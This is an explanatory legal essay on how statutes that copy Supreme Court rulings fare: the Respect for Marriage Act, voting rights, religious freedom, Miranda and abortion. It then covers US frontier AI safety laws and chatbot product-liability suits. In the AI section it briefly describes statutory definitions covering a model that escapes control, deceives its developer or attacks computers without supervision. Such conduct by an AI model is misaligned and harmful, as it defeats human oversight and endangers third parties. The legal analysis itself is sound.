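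In 1804 Congress extended the rule to non-court records, and that statute still requires "every court or office" in the country to give them the effect they have in their home state. Reppy (2024) argues that it already covers marriage licences. Later statutes deal with child custody and child support. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Steve Sanders on Full Faith and Credit*, Sanders points to the custody law, which stops a parent from taking a child to another state and starting the case again. Somin adds that if Congress cannot require states to recognise marriages, the custody law is in doubt too.

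DOMA is the most telling precedent, because its section 2 used the same power in the opposite direction, to let states refuse recognition. Wardle (2005), who had urged Congress to pass it, told senators that DOMA rested on congressional authority under the "Effects Clause". The law review article *Congress's Role in Full Faith and Credit* also found section 2 within that power. Someone who accepted that argument in 1996 would have trouble denying now that Congress can require recognition as well as let states withhold it. On the other side, The New Republic's *Credit Due*, written while DOMA was still a bill, objected that Congress had only ever used the power to carry out the full faith and credit guarantee, never to undermine it. That objection counts against DOMA but mostly doesn't apply to the new law's section 4, so both sides of the old argument have reasons to uphold the new law. Sanders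 concedes a weakness in the precedent, which is that nobody seriously tested Congress's power in DOMA, since most lawyers assumed that states could refuse to recognize same-sex marriages anyway.

Some opponents of the Act deny that Congress has this power. *Religious Liberty, 10th Amendment Infringed by So-Called Respect for Marriage Law* (2022), a column in the Louisiana newspaper L'Observateur, relies on the principle that powers not given to the federal government stay with the states. That principle is correct, but the Constitution expressly gives Congress this power. *“Respect for Marriage Act” Unconstitutional and Unenforceable*, in The New American, the magazine of the far-right John Birch Society, calls section 4 wrong and appeals to the clause's original purpose. The Convention delegate's remark and Marshall's opinion are early evidence of that purpose, and both favour Congress.

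A federal appeals decision from 2011 gives opponents a stronger argument. Two unmarried men had adopted a Louisiana-born child in New York, and Louisiana refused to issue a new birth certificate recognising both as parents. The court sided with Louisiana, reasoning that the clause binds state courts and not the officials who keep birth records. Section 4 applies largely to such officials, so a state could argue that Congress has extended the duty to people the clause never covered. The 1804 statute's reference to offices as well as courts counts against this, and Sanders calls the 2011 decision an outlier. But the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, so states can still make the argument.

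Jane Schacter, a constitutional law scholar at Stanford, expects opponents to bring a states' rights challenge. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Jane Schacter on Landmark Legislation to Protect Marriage Equality*, Schacter doubts the challenge would be strong but notes that the current Court can be "aggressive" in moving the law where it wants. *The Constitutionality of a Federal Law Mandating Marriage Equality* (Dorf, 2022) concludes that section 4 seems constitutional but that the issue "isn't entirely free from doubt". Dorf later warned that justices willing to overrule both *Obergefell* and *Windsor* might also be willing to misread the clause.

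Opponents with good lawyers mostly attacked the Act on grounds other than Congress's power to pass it. In *What You Should Know About the Respect for Marriage Act*, Baylor (2022) presented the case for Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group that organised letters against the bill. Baylor calls the Act unnecessary and a threat to religious freedom, but does not dispute Congress's power to pass it. This is only mild evidence that the power is sound, because opponents could still challenge it in a lawsuit.

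The Court could also uphold section 4 but read it narrowly, so that states had to recognize fewer rights. The Act protects any "right or claim arising from" a marriage, and Sanders was unsure whether this includes the parental status of a woman whose wife gives birth. Somin thinks it probably does, but expects litigation. Laycock and colleagues list the presumption that a married couple's child is legitimate among the protected rights.

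### Why Congress did not order states to marry couples

Dorf accepts the usual explanation for why the Act omits *Obergefell*'s requirement that states license same-sex marriages, which is that Congress lacks power over marriage itself. Congress usually relies on one of three powers when it tells states what to do, and each would be hard to use here.

Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, but justices have long used marriage as an example of something that power does not cover. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in a 1904 dissent that commerce depends on population, yet Congress could not "on that ground, undertake to regulate marriage and divorce". In 1995 and 2000, the Court rejected readings of the power that would have let Congress govern family law. Dorf contrasts marriage with abortion, which is a medical service and so an economic activity that Congress can regulate.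 Marriage has economic consequences, but it is not something people buy and sell.

Congress could instead attach conditions to federal grants. A condition has to relate to the programme the money pays for, and Dorf is not sure how many federally funded state programmes involve marriage. The Court has never voided a grant condition for failing this test, but Dorf can imagine it doing so if Congress tied Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to same-sex marriage.

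The main disagreement is over Congress's power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, which needs a constitutional right to enforce. Laycock and colleagues conclude that a statute ordering states to license same-sex marriages would be valid today but invalid if the Court overruled *Obergefell*. Dorf thinks such a statute could survive, because Congress could treat a ban on same-sex marriage as close to sex discrimination even after the Court had stopped calling the ban unconstitutional. In 2003 the Court upheld a federal law giving state employees family leave. Nobody thought the Constitution itself required such leave, but denying it was close enough to sex discrimination for Congress to act. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court held that firing someone for being gay is sex discrimination under federal employment law.

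The argument is clever, but it needs the votes of justices who have just overruled *Obergefell*. Dorf recognizes this difficulty, pointing to Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented in *Obergefell* and then joined the majority in *Bostock*, apparently seeing no contradiction. Carl Esbeck, who wrote the analysis with Laycock and two other professors, said more bluntly in a 2023 outline for Christian lawyers that "Congress cannot define marriage". All four professors nonetheless defend the Act as constitutional.

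Dorf would have preferred a law that copied all of *Obergefell*, but does not think the Act falls far short of it. A couple in Texas can take their time planning a wedding trip to Colorado, unlike someone who has to travel for an abortion.

### How close the Court is to overruling *Obergefell*

The Court has already declined to consider one direct request to overrule *Obergefell*. Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the 2015 ruling. A federal judge jailed her for contempt, and one couple later won $100,000 in damages. Davis asked the Supreme Court to rule that her religious beliefs gave her a defence and, more broadly, to overrule *Obergefell*, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Denies Review in Same-Sex Marriage Case* (2025). On November 10, 2025, the justices refused to hear the case and gave no reasons.

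It takes four of the nine justices to accept a case, so fewer than four voted to hear Davis's. Even a justice who wanted to reconsider *Obergefell* might have voted against hearing it, because it was mainly about whether an official had to pay damages, and preferred to wait for a case that raised the question more directly.

The justices' statements elsewhere suggest that the Court lacks the votes to overrule *Obergefell*. Only Thomas has called for overruling it, according to Sherman (2025), *Supreme Court rejects call to overturn its decision legalizing same-sex marriage nationwide*. Roberts has not spoken about it since dissenting. Barrett, who voted to overrule *Roe*, has suggested that marriage may be different from abortion because people relied on the ruling when they married and had children. While Davis's petition was pending, Alito told an academic conference, "I am not suggesting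 that the decision in that case should be overruled", as Audacy's *Alito says he won't move to overturn gay marriage ruling* reports.

Alito still criticizes *Obergefell*, however. In *So Ordered* (Alito, 2026), a collection of 19 speeches published in October, he calls it "perhaps the decisive point" in a national turn against religious liberty, according to The Advocate's *Samuel Alito blames marriage equality for America's 'decisive' turn 'against religious liberty'* (2026).

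If reliance keeps a justice like Barrett from overruling *Obergefell*, the Act may either weaken or strengthen that reason. On the day of the first House vote, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Five Thoughts About The Respect for Marriage Act* argued that passing the bill would largely answer the warning that *Obergefell* was next after *Dobbs*. A justice could similarly reason in an opinion that couples would keep most of their rights, so overruling would do less harm. But Congress's finding about the millions of people who have already married strengthens the reliance argument. Laycock and colleagues think any decision overruling *Obergefell* should expressly protect existing marriages, which would help the couple whom Alabama itself married in 2018 and whom section 4 does not cover.

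The campaign against *Obergefell* has become better organised outside the Court. On January 30, 2026, a coalition of 47 organisations launched "Greater Than", which calls for overturning the ruling on the ground that it put adults' desires ahead of children's needs. The Colson Center (2026), a Christian group, announced that it had joined, and The Washington Times (2026) lists Focus on the Family and the Family Research Council among the other members. Katy Faust, whose group Them Before Us leads the campaign, wants to change public opinion as well as the law, according to The Daily Signal's *Is the Campaign Against Gay Marriage Dividing the Right?* Faust also plans to offer proposals to state legislators, who could in time pass a law that gives the Court a test case. For now, Republican politicians are wary, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want Nothing to Do With Conservative Efforts to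 Ban Gay Marriage*.

In the summer of 2026, the Court allowed states to ban transgender girls from girls' sports. Talking Points Memo's *In SCOTUS Anti-Trans Decision, Christian Right Sees Path to Ending Obergefell* reports that Christian conservatives hailed the rulings as a first step toward that goal. But the rulings did not concern marriage, and in November Virginia's voters added a right to marry to their constitution. An early overruling looks unlikely, though *Roe* stood for nearly fifty years before a few appointments were enough to end it.

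### The power behind a statute

A statute that codifies a court ruling is only as strong as the constitutional power Congress uses to pass it. For the Respect for Marriage Act, Congress used its powers to decide what marriage means in federal law and to set the effect of state records in other states. Neither power let it require states to issue marriage licences. For requirements on AI developers, Congress would mostly rely on its power over interstate commerce.

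The power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment is the natural one for Congress to use when copying a constitutional ruling into statute, but it can be the worst choice because it largely depends on the ruling the statute is meant to replace. In the earlier example, an imaginary ruling entitles every prisoner to a weekly phone call. If Congress enacted that rule for the whole country and the Court then overruled itself, federal prisoners would keep the call because Congress controls federal prisons. For state prisons, Congress would probably have relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, and a state could now argue that there was no longer any right to enforce. Congress might then offer prison grants to states that allow the call, but some states would refuse the money.

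## How have other rules copied into statute fared when the Supreme Court changed course?

Congress has twice restored a protection the Supreme Court had dropped, for minority voters in 1982 and for religious exercise in 1993, by using its power to enforce constitutional amendments. The Court later cut both statutes back, partly because it thought that power did not reach so far. State laws protecting abortion held up much better when the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, because a state needs no special power to pass them. In a 1968 law on police questioning, Congress instead tried to get rid of a constitutional rule, and failed completely.

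### Voting rights

If a county elects ten legislators as a single district, the majority's candidates can win all ten seats, even where Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods could win two or three smaller districts. In 1970 Texas drew such districts for Dallas and Bexar counties, though it elected most of its House from single-member districts. Black voters in Dallas and Mexican Americans in Bexar County, which contains San Antonio, challenged these districts and won at the Supreme Court in *White v. Regester* (1973).

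The Court held that such districts are unconstitutional if they leave a racial group with "less opportunity" than other residents to take part in politics and elect legislators of their choice. A group could not prove this just by showing that its share of seats was smaller than its share of the population. The justices looked at local conditions, including Texas's history of official discrimination, a white-run organisation that controlled who ran as a Democrat in Dallas, and the language barrier facing Mexican Americans. They did not discuss whether Texas legislators had meant to discriminate.

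Seven years later the Court took a narrower view. Mobile, Alabama, chose its three city commissioners in citywide votes, and its Black residents, 35 percent of the population, had never elected a candidate of their choice. On April 22, 1980, the Court ruled for the city in *Mobile v. Bolden*. Four justices held that the Fifteenth Amendment, which bans racial discrimination in voting, forbids only intentional discrimination. They gave the same meaning to Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, whose wording followed the amendment's. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result and proposed a test about as hard to meet. Justice Byron White, who had written the 1973 opinion, dissented.

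*The Bolden Decision Stonewalls Black Aspirations* (McDonald, 1980) called the new standards for proving purpose "all but impossible to meet". That was a little too strong, because the Mobile plaintiffs went back to the lower courts and won, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bolden v. Mobile*. But few others tried, with private plaintiffs filing 10 such suits in the year after the ruling, down from 60 the year before, according to Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

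Congress responded in 1982. The House rewrote Section 2 to ban any voting rule that "results in" a denial of the right to vote on account of race, so that plaintiffs would no longer have to prove motive. A Senate subcommittee led by Orrin Hatch objected that this would require seats for minority groups in proportion to their population. Senator Bob Dole broke the deadlock with a second paragraph that copied the test from *White* almost word for word. The opinion had compared minority voters with "other residents in the district", which the statute changed to "other members of the electorate". Dole also copied the limit in *White* by stating that the law creates no right to proportional representation. President Ronald Reagan signed the amendment in June 1982.

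In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Court set out a test for applying the new text. Plaintiffs had to show that the minority group was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district, that its members voted alike, and that white voters usually voted together to defeat their candidates. A judge then weighed all the local circumstances, much as the Court had done in *White*. Researchers at the University of Michigan Law School counted 341 cases about diluted votes under the amended text. Plaintiffs won 171 of them, 108 by the end of 2002 and 63 afterwards. The researchers trace the decline partly to court decisions that narrowed the law.

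In 2013 the Court also disabled the Voting Rights Act's requirement that places with a history of discrimination get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Section 2 still applied nationwide, and it has no expiry date, according to Garrett's *The Voting Rights Act* (2023). In June 2023 the justices reaffirmed that Section 2 was constitutional as *Gingles* had read it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), but that reading lasted less than three more years.

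*Callais* began in Louisiana, where about a third of the population is Black but only one of the six congressional districts drawn in 2022 had a Black majority. A federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2. The state then drew a second majority-Black district, which ran about 250 miles from Baton Rouge to Shreveport to protect three leading Republicans in Congress. Other voters sued, arguing that the new map violated the Fourteenth Amendment by sorting people by race. On April 29, 2026, the Court agreed, six to three. It held that Section 2, correctly read, had never required the second district, so Louisiana had no sufficient reason to use race in drawing it.

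Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion relied first on the words Congress wrote in 1982, under which minority voters must not have "less opportunity than other members of the electorate". Alito therefore considered how much opportunity other voters have. A Republican in a mostly Democratic district has little chance of electing a Republican, and that chance depends on how the state drew the lines. The Court decided in 2019 that federal judges cannot hear complaints about partisan maps, so states may draw lines for party advantage. Alito concluded that minority voters are entitled only to whatever chance a state's lawful criteria happen to give them.

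Plaintiffs must now offer an alternative map drawn without using race that serves the state's political goals just as well. They must also show that voters divide by race in a way that party loyalty doesn't explain. Judges must give old discrimination much less weight than present-day discrimination. The original Louisiana plaintiffs failed at each step. Under their maps, Julia Letlow, a Republican, would have lost her seat in Congress, and their figures on racial voting didn't separate race from party.

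Alito's second argument was that Congress has no power to ban maps merely because they have unequal effects. He reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment bars only purposeful discrimination and that Congress may only enforce that ban, so such a law would create a right that the amendment does not contain. Section 2 would therefore be valid only if it applied where the evidence strongly suggests that a state discriminated on purpose. Alito found support in *White* itself, arguing that the facts of that case had made the intent to discriminate obvious.

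Kagan's dissent has the better account of what Congress did in 1982. In *White*, the Court had looked at whether the Texas districts in fact weakened minority votes, and Kagan's colleagues in the majority conceded that the opinion did not mention purpose. Congress copied the *White* test to get rid of the intent requirement in *Bolden*, because it had concluded that legislators can nearly always supply a respectable reason for a map. After the majority's ruling, Kagan wrote, "It is as if Congress had never amended Section 2." To show how much had changed, she imagined a compact, circular county that is 90 percent Black, in the middle of a state that is otherwise 90 percent white and votes differently. If the legislature cuts the circle into six slices and attaches each to a white district, the county's voters lose all influence. Section 2 used to forbid this, but now the state need only explain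 that it wanted to help a political party.

The majority replied that it did not require proof of intent, only a strong inference of it. An Alabama case soon suggested that challengers will rarely win under that standard. Three federal judges had found that Alabama drew its 2023 map to dilute Black votes, and they reached the same conclusion after *Callais*. On June 2 the Supreme Court let the state use the map anyway, as Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* recounts. The same article disputes Alito's account of Congress's power, because earlier rulings had let Congress ban some conduct that the Constitution allows, including literacy tests for voters.

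In August a federal appeals court also sent back a case that Black voters in Georgia had won in 2023 (Rice, 2026, *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters' redistricting win in Georgia*). On October 5 the Supreme Court did the same with two cases from Washington state (Hutzler, 2026, *With Voting Rights Act gutted, Supreme Court vacates discrimination finding*). Six Southern states redrew their congressional maps after *Callais*. Republicans gained less than they had hoped in the November midterms because Black turnout rose sharply, according to the election law professor Travis Crum (quoted in Schoenherr, 2026, *WashU Expert*). Crum expects larger effects after 2030, when every state redraws its maps.

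Congress dealt with *Bolden* by rewriting the statute. That may not work after *Callais*, because Alito tied the Court's reading of the statute to a constitutional limit. Nicholas Stephanopoulos, a Harvard law professor quoted in Roll Call's *Redistricting decision hamstrings potential congressional response* (2026), doubts that Congress can override the decision directly. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for voting rights, says Congress "still has broad authority" to undo much of the damage. Both could be right if Congress acts indirectly. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) lists race-neutral options, such as having independent commissions draw the maps. These options wouldn't depend on the Fifteenth Amendment, because a separate clause of the Constitution lets Congress regulate its own elections, but they wouldn't cover a city commission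 like Mobile's. *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (Wang, 2026) includes state voting rights acts among the few protections left.

The 1982 amendment still gave minority voters more than forty years of protection that *Bolden* would have denied them. Its history also shows a weakness of copying a court's words. Congress copied the test from *White* into the statute but left the statement that intent was irrelevant to a committee report, so later justices who read *White* differently could read the statute differently too.

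### Religious exercise

A South Carolina textile mill fired Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist, for refusing to work on Saturdays, and the state then denied her unemployment benefits. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a state could burden someone's religious practice in this way only if it had a compelling interest in doing so. The Court used a similar test in 1972 to excuse Amish teenagers from high school. But believers often lost under the test, particularly in cases about taxes, prisons and the armed forces.

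In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Court largely abandoned its earlier protection for religious practice. Oregon had denied unemployment benefits to two drug counsellors whose employer fired them for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a Native American Church ceremony. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Constitution does not excuse believers from a neutral law that applies to everybody. Legislatures could still grant exemptions by statute, though Scalia accepted that small religions would probably have a harder time getting them.

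Congress responded with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which passed the Senate by 97 votes to 3. Its stated purpose is to restore the test from *Sherbert* and the Amish case, both cited by name in the text. Under the Act, government may substantially burden a person's religious exercise only to further a compelling interest, and only by the least restrictive means. Congress applied this rule to federal, state and local governments.

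St. Peter Catholic Church in Boerne, Texas, had become too small for its congregation, and the archbishop applied for a permit to enlarge it. The city refused because the building was in a historic district, and the archbishop sued under the Act. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Court held that Congress could not impose the Act on states and cities.

In *Boerne*, Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the Fourteenth Amendment lets Congress enforce constitutional rights, which includes preventing and remedying violations, but that the Court decides what the rights are. If Congress could redefine them, an ordinary law could change the Constitution. Preventive laws must show "congruence and proportionality" between the violations and the remedy. Congress had found hardly any recent laws that aimed to harm a religion, yet the Religious Freedom Restoration Act opened every law in the country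 to challenge. It also required the least restrictive means in every case, which the rulings it claimed to restore had not always done. Kennedy cited the Voting Rights Act, which had a long record of discrimination behind it, as an example of proper enforcement. Twenty-nine years later, the Court narrowed that Act in *Callais*, where Alito relied on Kennedy's reasoning.

The Act still binds the federal government, since Congress controls its own agencies. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), customs officers had seized a religious group's sacramental tea because it contained a banned hallucinogen. The Court ruled unanimously for the group, even though federal drug law made no exception for the tea and the Constitution, after *Smith*, did not require one. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), five justices held that the Act excused some family-owned companies from paying for employees' contraceptives.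 They doubted that Congress had meant to tie the Act to the old rulings, so the statute protected more than the earlier doctrine had.

Congress also restored some of the lost protection by using other powers. A 1994 law, which binds the states, protects ceremonial peyote use by members of Indian tribes, for whom Congress has wide authority to legislate. A 2000 law restored the strict test for prisoners and for land-use disputes like the one in Boerne. It relied mainly on Congress's powers to attach conditions to federal money and to regulate interstate commerce, and the Court has applied its prison provisions several times. More than twenty states have passed their own versions of the 1993 Act.

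This history suggests that the federal half of the Respect for Marriage Act would be safer than its duty on states. *Boerne* does not settle what would happen to that duty, which rests on a different power.

### Police warnings

In *Dickerson v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court refused to let a 1968 law displace the *Miranda* warnings. The law, Section 3501 of Title 18, made the warnings only one of several factors in deciding whether a confession was voluntary, along with how long the police had held the suspect before a first court appearance. The case doesn't show how a codified rule fares when the Court changes course, because the law didn't codify *Miranda* and the Court didn't abandon it.

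The law had almost no effect for three decades because the Justice Department, under presidents of both parties, rarely relied on it. In Charles Dickerson's case, a federal appeals court applied it even though prosecutors had not asked it to. At the Supreme Court, the department agreed with Dickerson that the law was unconstitutional, so the justices appointed a law professor, Paul Cassell, to defend it.

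Cassell had a serious argument, because the Court had spent years creating exceptions to *Miranda* and describing the warnings as a safeguard that went beyond what the Constitution itself demands. If so, the warnings were only a rule of evidence, which Congress can change for federal courts. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who had written some of those descriptions, answered for the majority that the Court had always applied *Miranda* to state trials too. The Court can only hold state courts to federal law, so the rule had to come from the Constitution. Scalia objected in dissent that the majority never quite said that an unwarned confession violates the Constitution.

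The Court has since moved some way towards Scalia's view. In *Vega v. Tekoh* (2022), it held that a suspect cannot sue an officer for damages merely for failing to give the warnings, because that failure does not in itself violate the Fifth Amendment. If the justices ever overruled *Miranda*, Section 3501 would still be in the US Code, and federal judges could start applying it in place of the *Miranda* rule. Texas, by contrast, has written the warnings into its own code of criminal procedure, so its courts would still require them for most confessions in custody.

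### Abortion

State abortion laws are the clearest evidence that codification can work. When the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* on June 24, 2022, sixteen states and Washington, D.C., already had statutes protecting abortion. Connecticut passed its law in 1990, and Nevada's voters confirmed an older one the same year. Maryland and Washington state followed in 1991, Maine in 1993, California in 2002 and Hawaii in 2006. The other nine acted after 2016, as new appointments made an overruling more likely: Delaware and Oregon in 2017; New York, Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont in 2019; Massachusetts in 2020; and New Jersey and Colorado in 2022. Colorado's law passed less than three months before the decision.

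Most of these statutes copy *Roe*'s main rule, protecting abortion until the fetus could survive outside the womb, and after that if the patient's life or health is at risk. A few set no time limit. Like the imaginary Ohio law on prisoners' phone calls, they state the rule in their own words, so they did not depend on *Roe* remaining law. Abortion stayed legal in all sixteen states, and none of them needed a new law to keep it legal.

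The other thirty-four states had no such statute. Thirteen had passed "trigger" laws to ban most abortions if the Court overruled *Roe*, and several had older bans that could take effect again. Missouri's ban took effect on the day of the decision. By the end of 2022, twelve states were enforcing bans on nearly all abortions: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas and West Virginia.

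Abortion also remained legal in some states that had no protective statute. New Mexico had repealed its old ban in 2021 and passed no new one. Courts in several other states had found a right to abortion in the state constitution, but such rulings can be overruled, as *Roe* was. Iowa's highest court overruled its own decision a week before *Dobbs*, and Florida's did so in April 2024. Both states now ban most abortions after about six weeks.

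Much of the difference between the two groups comes from politics. The states that protected abortion by statute were mostly those whose legislators would never have banned it, so the comparison overstates the statutes' own effect. Nevada and Wisconsin are a fairer comparison, since both are closely divided states that Joe Biden narrowly won in 2020. Nevada's abortion statute can be changed only by voters because of the 1990 vote, and its clinics stayed open even after a Republican governor took office in 2023. Wisconsin had relied on *Roe*. Its clinics stopped providing abortions on the day of the decision because of the 1849 ban, and did not start again until September 2023, after a trial judge read the old law more narrowly. This comparison is still imperfect, because Democrats controlled Nevada's legislature and Republicans controlled Wisconsin's. But a clear statute would have prevented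 Wisconsin's patients from losing nearly fifteen months of access during the dispute over the 1849 law.

No federal statute replaced *Roe*. The Women's Health Protection Act would have created a national right to provide and obtain abortions, and the House passed it in September 2021 by 218 votes to 211. In the Senate, where it needed 60 votes to end debate, it got 46 in February 2022 and 49 on May 11, nine days after Politico published a leaked draft of *Dobbs*. The bill went beyond *Roe* by overriding many state restrictions that the Court had allowed. Two Republican senators who supported abortion rights, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, preferred a narrower version that never came to a vote, but their votes would not have been enough to end debate. The Respect for Marriage Act, which required much less of the states, passed the same 60-vote threshold in November 2022.

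### The cases by kind of reversal

These four histories cannot give a success rate. They are well known largely because the Supreme Court ruled on them, and statutes that work without dispute seldom reach the Court. A different selection would give a different impression. It might include the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which kept insurance regulation with the states after the Court changed its mind about interstate commerce, or *Trump v. Slaughter*, on the President's power to dismiss agency members. The table sorts the cases by the kind of reversal, with *Dickerson* last because the Court did not reverse itself there.

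| Kind of reversal | Ruling | Statute | What happened | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn protection | *Dobbs* (2022) | Abortion laws in sixteen states and D.C. | All kept abortion legal | A state can keep a rule by ordinary legislation, if it has the votes |
| Withdrawn protection | *Smith* (1990) | Religious Freedom Restoration Act (1993), as applied to the federal government | Still in force, and broader than the old rulings | Congress can bind its own agencies securely |
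| Withdrawn protection, with a narrowed reading | *Bolden* (1980) | 1982 amendment of Section 2 | Restored the *White* test until 2026 | Congress can correct the Court, sometimes for decades |
| Narrowed reading, tied to a constitutional limit | *Callais* (2026) | The same amendment | Plaintiffs now need strong evidence of intent | Copied words can change meaning, and Congress may be unable to change them back |
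| Constitutional bar | *Boerne* (1997) | Religious Freedom Restoration Act, as applied to the states | Unenforceable after less than four years | A statute fails where Congress lacks the power to pass it |
| None, since the Court kept its rule | *Dickerson* (2000) | Section 3501 (1968) | Unenforceable, but still in the US Code | A statute cannot give people less than the Constitution requires |

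## Do any AI safety requirements rest on a court ruling that a statute could copy?

The current AI safety requirements in the United States did not begin as court rulings, so no legislature can codify them the way Congress codified *Windsor*. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote theirs as statutes, and the President set up a voluntary federal scheme by executive order. The exception is liability law, the rules on when a company must pay for harm it causes, because American judges have largely made those rules themselves. Several lawsuits now ask judges to apply liability law to AI developers, and a legislature could copy any rule those judges adopt.

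### Three state laws

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026 to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including writing, publishing and following a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. Under the law, a catastrophe is an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model helped someone make a weapon such as a biological one, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without real human supervision, or escaped control.

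Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So a model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might well fall outside the reporting duty.

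New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions nearly word for word. It also sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office that large developers must register with and fund.

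Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and the governor signed it in July 2026. It adds a yearly check by independent auditors, who must see the unredacted versions of a developer's documents. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups objected that nobody has yet set standards for AI safety auditors. Akerman, a law firm that analysed the bill before the signing, calls that concern "substantial".

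| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
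| Who can sue a developer for breaking the safety rules | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

The Illinois dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Akerman's earlier account also dates the law's core duties to 2028.

All three laws require a developer to disclose its safety plans and follow them, but none directly requires the plans to be good. Earlier drafts went further, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers, before training a model, to build in a way to shut it down completely. New York's original act banned releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amended act does not. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in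 its opening findings, as something public safety partly depends on.

The California and New York laws also leave "rights or remedies under existing law" unchanged, so it is still mostly up to judges whether a developer must take reasonable care not to hurt people.

### The federal position

In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Developers are not obliged to take part, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is in effect a licensing system. The terms are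 largely secret. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, has sued to make four federal bodies disclose them and name the companies taking part, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

Congress could enact the framework as a statute so that a later president could not end it simply by revoking the order. This is unrelated to protecting a rule from a court that overrules its own earlier decision.

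Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three broader proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, an area otherwise left to judges.

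### Why there is no ruling to copy

Legislators acted first on AI safety. Courts then interpret the new statutes or decide whether they violate the Constitution, for example its protection of free speech.

A constitutional ruling that requires AI safety is hard to imagine, because the Constitution mostly restrains governments and AI developers are private companies. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county officials had strong reason to suspect that a father was beating his four-year-old son, but left the boy with him. The father then beat the boy so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated the boy's rights, because the Due Process Clause does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence. If the clause did not require the county to protect the boy, it is very unlikely to require a government to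 protect people from a company's software.

The remaining kind of court-made rule, the common law, is the easiest to copy. A state legislature needs no special power to write a liability rule into statute, just as it needed none to protect abortion.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Negligence and product liability are the parts of the common law that matter most here. Under negligence, someone who owes others a duty of care must pay for injuries caused by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability is stricter. In many states, the seller of a dangerously defective product must pay even if it was careful. Neither applies automatically to software, and courts have long separated products from the information in them. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book are not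 a product. The same court accepted that aeronautical charts are different because they are more like a compass than a book.

A chatbot has features of both, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google that autumn. *Ensuring AI Safety*, by Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers brought the case, calls it the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

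In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The alleged defects included the failure to check users' ages and the lack of a way to report problems. Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the companies had released something that created a foreseeable risk. She allowed claims against Google too, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product.

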